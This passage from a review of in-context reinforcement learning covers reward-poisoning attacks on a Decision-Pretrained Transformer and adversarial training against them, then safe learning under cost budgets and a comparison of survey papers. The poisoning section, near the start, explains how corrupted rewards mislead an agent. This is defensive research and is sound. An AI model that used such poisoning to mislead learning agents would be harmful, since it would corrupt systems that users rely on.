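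The false tests were accidental, but an adversary can choose the errors that do the most damage. Suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.8 and option B gives 0.5, and an attacker subtracts 1 from A's reward in 40% of rounds. A's observed average is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is below B's. Ordinary noise averages out over many tries, but this attack lowers the average itself, so more tries make the agent more confident that B is better.

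Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) to recover from such attacks. They paired it with 200 attackers, one per training task. Each attacker learned to alter rewards to lower DPT's true reward, and was penalized for large changes. DPT learned to predict the best action from the altered record, and both sides kept adapting to each other. The table shows regret over 500 rounds on new bandits with five options, where the attacks affected 40% of rounds.

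| Method | Attacker trained against this method | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT trained with attackers | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB adapted for corrupted rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |

Training with attackers more than halved DPT's regret under a trained attack but gave no advantage under a random one. The network had apparently learned to counter the typical behavior of trained attackers rather than to discount odd rewards in general. An attacker that adapted to the network's choices during the run raised the network's regret to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1 but raised regret without any attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

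Protection also lowered reward when there was no attack in a small Dark Room with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other. Without an attack, the protected network earned 267 per episode and the ordinary one 307. When each network faced an attacker trained against it, the protected one earned 242 and the ordinary one 144. Like ordinary DPT, the method depends on labels that give the best action. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of those labels in the bandit test with the second-best option, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

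These are small networks trained for the purpose, so the results do not show that a language model could recover the same way. Run and Ding list context poisoning among the field's open problems.

### Learning within a safety budget

Even an accurate reward may not account for damage the agent does while learning. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving each action a cost in addition to its reward. For example, stepping on an obstacle might have a cost of 1. The user sets a budget δ, and the agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost of every episode within δ.

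The cost enters the network's input in two ways. The record lists past costs beside past rewards, which lets the network learn where the dangers are. The network also receives the budget for the rest of the episode, which starts at δ, so the user can make it more or less cautious without retraining. Their method, SCARED, uses reinforcement pretraining to maximise

total reward − λ × Σ max(0, expected episode cost − δ),

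where the sum runs over episodes. The penalty weight λ rises during training as long as the costliest episode exceeds the budget. With a budget of 5, episodes that cost 8 and 3 incur penalties of 3λ and 0. The network gains nothing by being more cautious than the budget requires, and a cheap episode cannot make up for an expensive one.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues made two of their tests harder than the usual search for a new goal. In a grid world and a simulated navigation task, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges during testing, so the network could not rely on interpolating between familiar positions. The network could not see the goals or obstacles, and had to learn about obstacles by hitting them. A third test used running robots with speed limits that had not appeared in training.

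Reward rose and cost fell over successive episodes in all three tests, and larger budgets led to higher rewards. The highest episode cost closely followed the chosen budget. A safe version of Algorithm Distillation adapted more slowly in the grid world and failed on the running tasks. Because a collision budget still permits collisions, the method doesn't suit tasks where a single accident is unacceptable. It also protects only against dangers the cost signal measures.

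SCARED does not explicitly check whether an action's predicted future cost fits within the remaining budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds this check. Several trained networks each predict the future cost of every candidate action, and Q-Barrier uses the highest prediction. If that prediction exceeds the remaining budget by x, Q-Barrier multiplies the action's weight by exp(−x). An action predicted to exceed the budget by 1 keeps 37% of its weight, and one predicted to exceed it by 3 keeps 5%.

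| Test | Reward, SCARED | Reward, Q-Barrier | Cost, SCARED | Cost, Q-Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

On HalfCheetah, the lower cost came with a 39% loss of reward, possibly because the network predicted that robot's movements least accurately. In the two navigation tasks, Q-Barrier had higher costs than SCARED in the first episode or two and lower costs later. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues prove a bound on how far the safety margin can shrink in one step, but the bound depends on the prediction errors and does not guarantee safety over a whole run. The method can still choose an action that is predicted to exceed the cost limit.

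Average costs can also hide frequent or large violations. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, November 2026) therefore reports how often each method exceeded its budget and by how much. Its new method, A-Lag, penalizes actions with a high predicted cost, making them less likely, and increases the penalty after any episode that exceeds the budget. The penalty starts at zero, so it has no effect in the first episode.

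A-Lag had a lower average cost than safe Algorithm Distillation in all five environments. On HalfCheetah, however, it exceeded the budget more often (in 15.8% of episodes, compared with 12.3%), though by less each time (about 13, compared with 20). On Ant, it exceeded the budget about half as often (18.4% compared with 35.6%) but by about twice as much each time (12 compared with 6), so the average excess per episode was about the same.

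## What do the surveys of the area establish?

The existing surveys largely agree on what in-context reinforcement learning is and how developers train models for it, but none measures how well it works overall. Experiments differ so much in their tasks and metrics that one study rarely confirms another. Surveys could in principle show which conclusions hold across them.

### Scope and selection

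Moeini and colleagues published the first general survey of in-context reinforcement learning in February 2025. It covers pretraining methods, the contents of the context, network architectures, test methods, and what theory can explain.

Run and Ding start from that general account, and their July 2026 survey concentrates on environments that change while the agent is acting. They describe each test by what changes, how the change unfolds and how directly the agent can observe it. For example, an unannounced switch in rewards is "reward/abrupt/partial", and hidden physical rules that come and go are "dynamics/recurring/latent". The labels matter because an agent that receives an announcement only has to follow it, whereas an agent without one has to infer the switch from its rewards, so success at the first task is little evidence of success at the second.

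ICRL grew out of meta-reinforcement learning, in which training across many tasks produces a learning algorithm. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) divides that field by how much experience the agent gets on each new task. "Few-shot" methods must adapt within a handful of episodes, while "many-shot" methods aim for general-purpose algorithms that can take much longer. ICRL mostly belongs with the few-shot methods that the survey calls "black box", in which a network maps its whole history to an action without a prescribed update rule. Meta-reinforcement learning also includes methods such as MAML, which falls outside ICRL because it adjusts the weights for each new task.

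Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) devote much of *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* to bandit algorithms that help run language models, for instance by choosing training data or deciding which of several models should answer a question. Only a small part of the survey covers language models that read a record of rewards and choose the next option themselves.

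| Survey | How the authors chose papers | Prompted language models |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Major conferences and workshops from 2017 to 2022, plus selected other papers | Mostly too recent for the search |
| Moeini and colleagues | No search method given | Hardly treated |
| Chen, Lv and Xie | About 30 search terms, over 300 candidates, over 100 core papers | Central, mostly as parts of larger systems |
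| Run and Ding | No search method given | Included under conditions |

Meta-reinforcement learning, the older field, has newer overviews. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2025) republished their survey as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, with the same division into few-shot and many-shot work. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, traces landmark algorithms up to DeepMind's AdA and formally defines the performance measures. It focuses more on how the field developed than on checking its results.

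### Where they agree

Both surveys of ICRL require the weights to stay fixed while the model adapts. Beck and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a learned algorithm turns experience into a policy and may change some of the policy's parameters. Run and Ding explain that the stricter rule is useful because, if the weights also change, an improvement could come from ordinary training instead of the context. The two surveys agree on how to define ICRL, and no experiment could confirm or refute a definition.

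The surveys of ICRL recognise the same two training routes, supervised pretraining and reinforcement pretraining. Moeini and colleagues use these routes to divide the work. Run and Ding sort methods mainly by how they manage context, but their categories include both supervised methods (Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer) and reinforcement methods (AdA, AMAGO and ReLIC). The division works well for purpose-built networks but poorly for general language models, which learn mostly from text.

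The surveys agree less on how much experience the context must contain. Moeini and colleagues require several trajectories, because a single trajectory from a fixed policy shows what the policy does but not how behaviour should change in response to the results. Beck and colleagues likewise describe a trial as a series of episodes on the same task. Run and Ding, however, also accept adaptation within the current episode. A long episode can reveal a task's hidden rules before it ends, and a bandit problem does not need separate episodes. All three therefore require enough experience to identify what works, which takes several episodes in a task like Dark Room.

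### Does a prompted language model count?

Suppose a language model writes a story, receives a score, and then writes a better story with the first story and its score in the prompt. The surveys would differ from one another in how they classify this.

For Beck and colleagues, meta-reinforcement learning requires training across a set of tasks that improves how the agent adapts, so it is unclear whether a model trained on ordinary text would qualify. Moeini and colleagues require the forward pass to carry out a reinforcement learning algorithm, and nobody has shown that this happens in a model writing stories. Chen, Lv and Xie set no such condition and group studies by the job the language model does, so a model that chooses actions from a written record counts as one kind of decision rule.

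Run and Ding count a prompted model as an "extended" case of ICRL if it acts repeatedly and feedback in its context changes its later decisions. Ordinary chatbot memory and looking up a document to answer one question do not qualify. Run and Ding warn that success in a text environment may come from following instructions, recognising a familiar task or retrieving a near-copy of the solution. Many papers on language-model agents lack numerical rewards or a comparison without memory, which makes these explanations hard to rule out.

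Run and Ding recommend comparing a model's performance with no memory, its latest attempts, the full transcript, a summary, retrieved memories, the correct current rules, and deliberately outdated memories. These comparisons would show which memory helps, but none keeps the attempts the same and changes only their scores. They therefore can't show whether a model that does better with the full transcript is using the scores or just rereading its old attempts. Three months later, Kwon, Koh and colleagues made the missing comparison and found that flipping the rewards did little harm.

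The survey by Moeini and colleagues came out too early to settle this dispute. Three of its authors, Amir Moeini, Rohan Chandra and Shangtong Zhang, also co-wrote *Reward Is Enough* (Song and colleagues), the main paper arguing that language models learn from rewards in context. The overlap does not make either work wrong, but it means the survey is not independent support for the later paper. Even *Reward Is Enough* is cautious about the earlier bandit research, reporting that language models often needed artificial help in those tests and remained "uncompetitive with algorithmic baselines".

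Chen, Lv and Xie reach a similar view of models that choose options from a written record. They cite work by Hazime and colleagues in which such choices drifted at random and depended on the temperature setting, and short runs of luck could look like lasting trends. They recommend combining language models with structured summaries, restricted choices or outside evaluators. This advice for building better systems fits the experiments in which summary tables and UCB calculations helped, but it does not address whether the model can learn on its own.

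### Is the generalisation remarkable?

Moeini and colleagues call the generalisation of ICRL systems since 2022 "remarkable". Earlier networks such as RL² may only have recognised tasks like those they were trained on, whereas Algorithm Distillation also learned bandit tasks in which the usual payoff pattern was reversed.

OmniRL succeeded on standard control tasks after training on random worlds, which supports the surveys. But Vintix II scored only 0.14 on new kinds of Meta-World task without demonstrations. "Remarkable" is therefore a better description of how models handle some changes in goals, payoffs and physical settings than of how they handle new robot skills.

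Beck and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this limit. Training a learning algorithm on one set of tasks can make it learn similar tasks faster but also make it less general. Their example is a robot chef that practises in many kitchens and can then adapt quickly to an unfamiliar one. The practice helps because kitchens have a lot in common, so it may not help in a workshop or a garden.

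The claim would be easier to test if it specified how different the new task must be and how well the model must do. For example, it might require a network to score at least halfway between random play and an expert, without demonstrations, on tasks that need movements absent from its training. Vintix II would fail that test on Meta-World, and success on new goal positions alone would not count.

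### Does the forward pass run a learning algorithm?

Moeini and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that the network carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm, yet they make this part of their definition of ICRL. A network can therefore improve steadily with experience and still not count as ICRL until somebody works out what it computes, so most of the systems they survey qualify only provisionally. Run and Ding avoid this problem by defining ICRL in terms of behaviour.

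The best later support comes from Liang and Lai, but they trained their network to copy a known update rule, so their result is stronger evidence that a network can run a learning algorithm than that ordinary training leads to one. The experiment closest to the survey's view had already appeared in 2024, led by Jiuqi Wang and Ethan Blaser, who also co-wrote the survey.

Chen, Du and colleagues found that Decision-Pretrained Transformers fail the tests for exact posterior sampling. This counts against one proposed algorithm, but the hypothesis is only that the network runs *some* algorithm, and a network that fails these tests might be running a different one. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to name an algorithm in advance and derive a prediction that rival explanations do not share. They could then change the relevant signal inside the network and check whether its choices change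 as predicted.

### Why the results cannot be added up

None of these surveys pools ICRL results into one average effect with a margin of error, as systematic reviews in medicine often do with comparable trials. They therefore cannot establish how much a typical system gains from its context or how often such systems fail.

Neither Moeini and colleagues nor Run and Ding state how they searched for papers, so readers cannot tell how many unfavourable results they left out. Run and Ding also exclude some topics because of a "user-specified scope" that they do not explain. Beck and colleagues describe their search but do not claim it was exhaustive, and most of the papers they found came from three conferences. If reviewers at those conferences prefer methods that beat their competitors, the survey will under-represent failures.

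Chen, Lv and Xie conducted the most systematic search, but they screened papers for how closely each combined bandits with language models, not for the quality of the experiments. Their summaries also need checking against the original papers. For example, they say Park and colleagues' study of regret shows that language models can "adapt online reward structures", but in that study the experimenters set the losses and the models only chose among the options.

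Even with a complete collection of papers, the results would be hard to combine. The studies that Chen, Lv and Xie list measure total reward, regret, click-through rate, time to convergence and several other quantities, and their tasks range from simulated bandits to film recommendations.

Two studies that both report total reward may count different episodes. Beck and colleagues explain that some researchers count every episode, while others leave out the rewards from an initial period of exploration. In the earlier three-episode example, trying the uncertain option B first earned 2.1 on average, 17% more than the 1.8 from always choosing the safe option A. If the first episode is left out, the same behavior earns 1.6 and 1.2, and the lead doubles to 33%. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* adds that papers often explain their performance measures only in figures or captions,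 so a reader may not know which total they used.

An average over episodes also may not show whether the agent learned anything. One agent might earn 8 in each of ten episodes, while another rises steadily from 3.5 to 12.5. Both average 8, but only the second improved. Averages across separate runs can mislead too, because a chance event early in a run can affect everything that later enters the context. If half of the runs settle on an option that yields 0.9 and the other half on one that yields 0.1, the average is 0.5, which no run typically earns.

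Run and Ding therefore set out what each type of method would have to demonstrate in a changing environment, and which results fall short:

| Type of method | Often insufficient | What it should demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | Improvement on new but unchanging tasks | Different behaviour once old evidence becomes invalid |
| Supervised pretraining | Higher reward with more demonstrations | Correct choices when old and new evidence conflict |
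| Long-context reinforcement pretraining | Better results with a longer memory | Use of late evidence despite outdated early evidence |
| Retrieval | Better results than without retrieval | Selection of valid memories over similar but invalid ones |

Results in the middle column can still be good evidence of learning in a stable environment. The original Dark Room experiments, for example, set out to show improvement on a new, unchanging task. Such results are insufficient only as evidence that the same model will cope with change. Run and Ding do not grade the published studies against these standards, so the table is a guide for future experiments.

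The surveys are also not fully independent. Jacob Beck and Shimon Whiteson wrote both the survey of meta-reinforcement learning and the first survey of ICRL, and Run and Ding rely on that ICRL survey for their general account of the field. The surveys' agreement on terms shows that a common usage has developed, but it adds little evidence about what the models can do.

### The open problems

In 2023, Beck and colleagues named three main problems: making few-shot methods work on a broader range of tasks, making many-shot methods easier to optimise, and reducing the cost of training. Larger task generators such as XLand-MiniGrid have since made more tasks available, though Vintix II's results suggest that working across a broad range of tasks is still a problem. Chen, Lv and Xie emphasise sparse and noisy feedback, and rewards that arrive only after many steps. They also report that few studies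 prove strong regret guarantees, and that those guarantees often depend on the language model already having accurate knowledge of the task.

Run and Ding list 12 problems and judge how much work exists on each. They consider three "seeded", meaning that researchers have a direct starting point, such as early benchmarks for recovery after a change. They consider seven partly seeded, including memories that remain useful when a tool changes and exploration when the meaning of the feedback shifts. They regard only two as open: theory for a limited context that contains outdated evidence, and defences against deliberately poisoned context.

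For the theory, they suggest looking for a bound of the form

dynamic regret ≤ cost of environmental change + context errors + model errors.

Context errors include retrieving an outdated memory or losing an important event in a summary, and model errors come from the limits of the frozen network. Run and Ding stress that this is not yet a theorem. If somebody proved a version of it, developers could tell whether a slow recovery called for a better network or better-chosen context. The two kinds of error are now easy to confuse, because a capable model with the wrong memories can earn the same reward as a weak model with the right ones.

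Run and Ding's assessment of poisoned context needs a qualification because it does not mention that Sasnauskas and colleagues had already trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer against reward attacks in 2025. That study covered small bandits and grid tasks with fixed underlying rewards, so it does not resolve the harder case that concerns Run and Ding, in which an agent must distinguish an attack from a real change in the environment.
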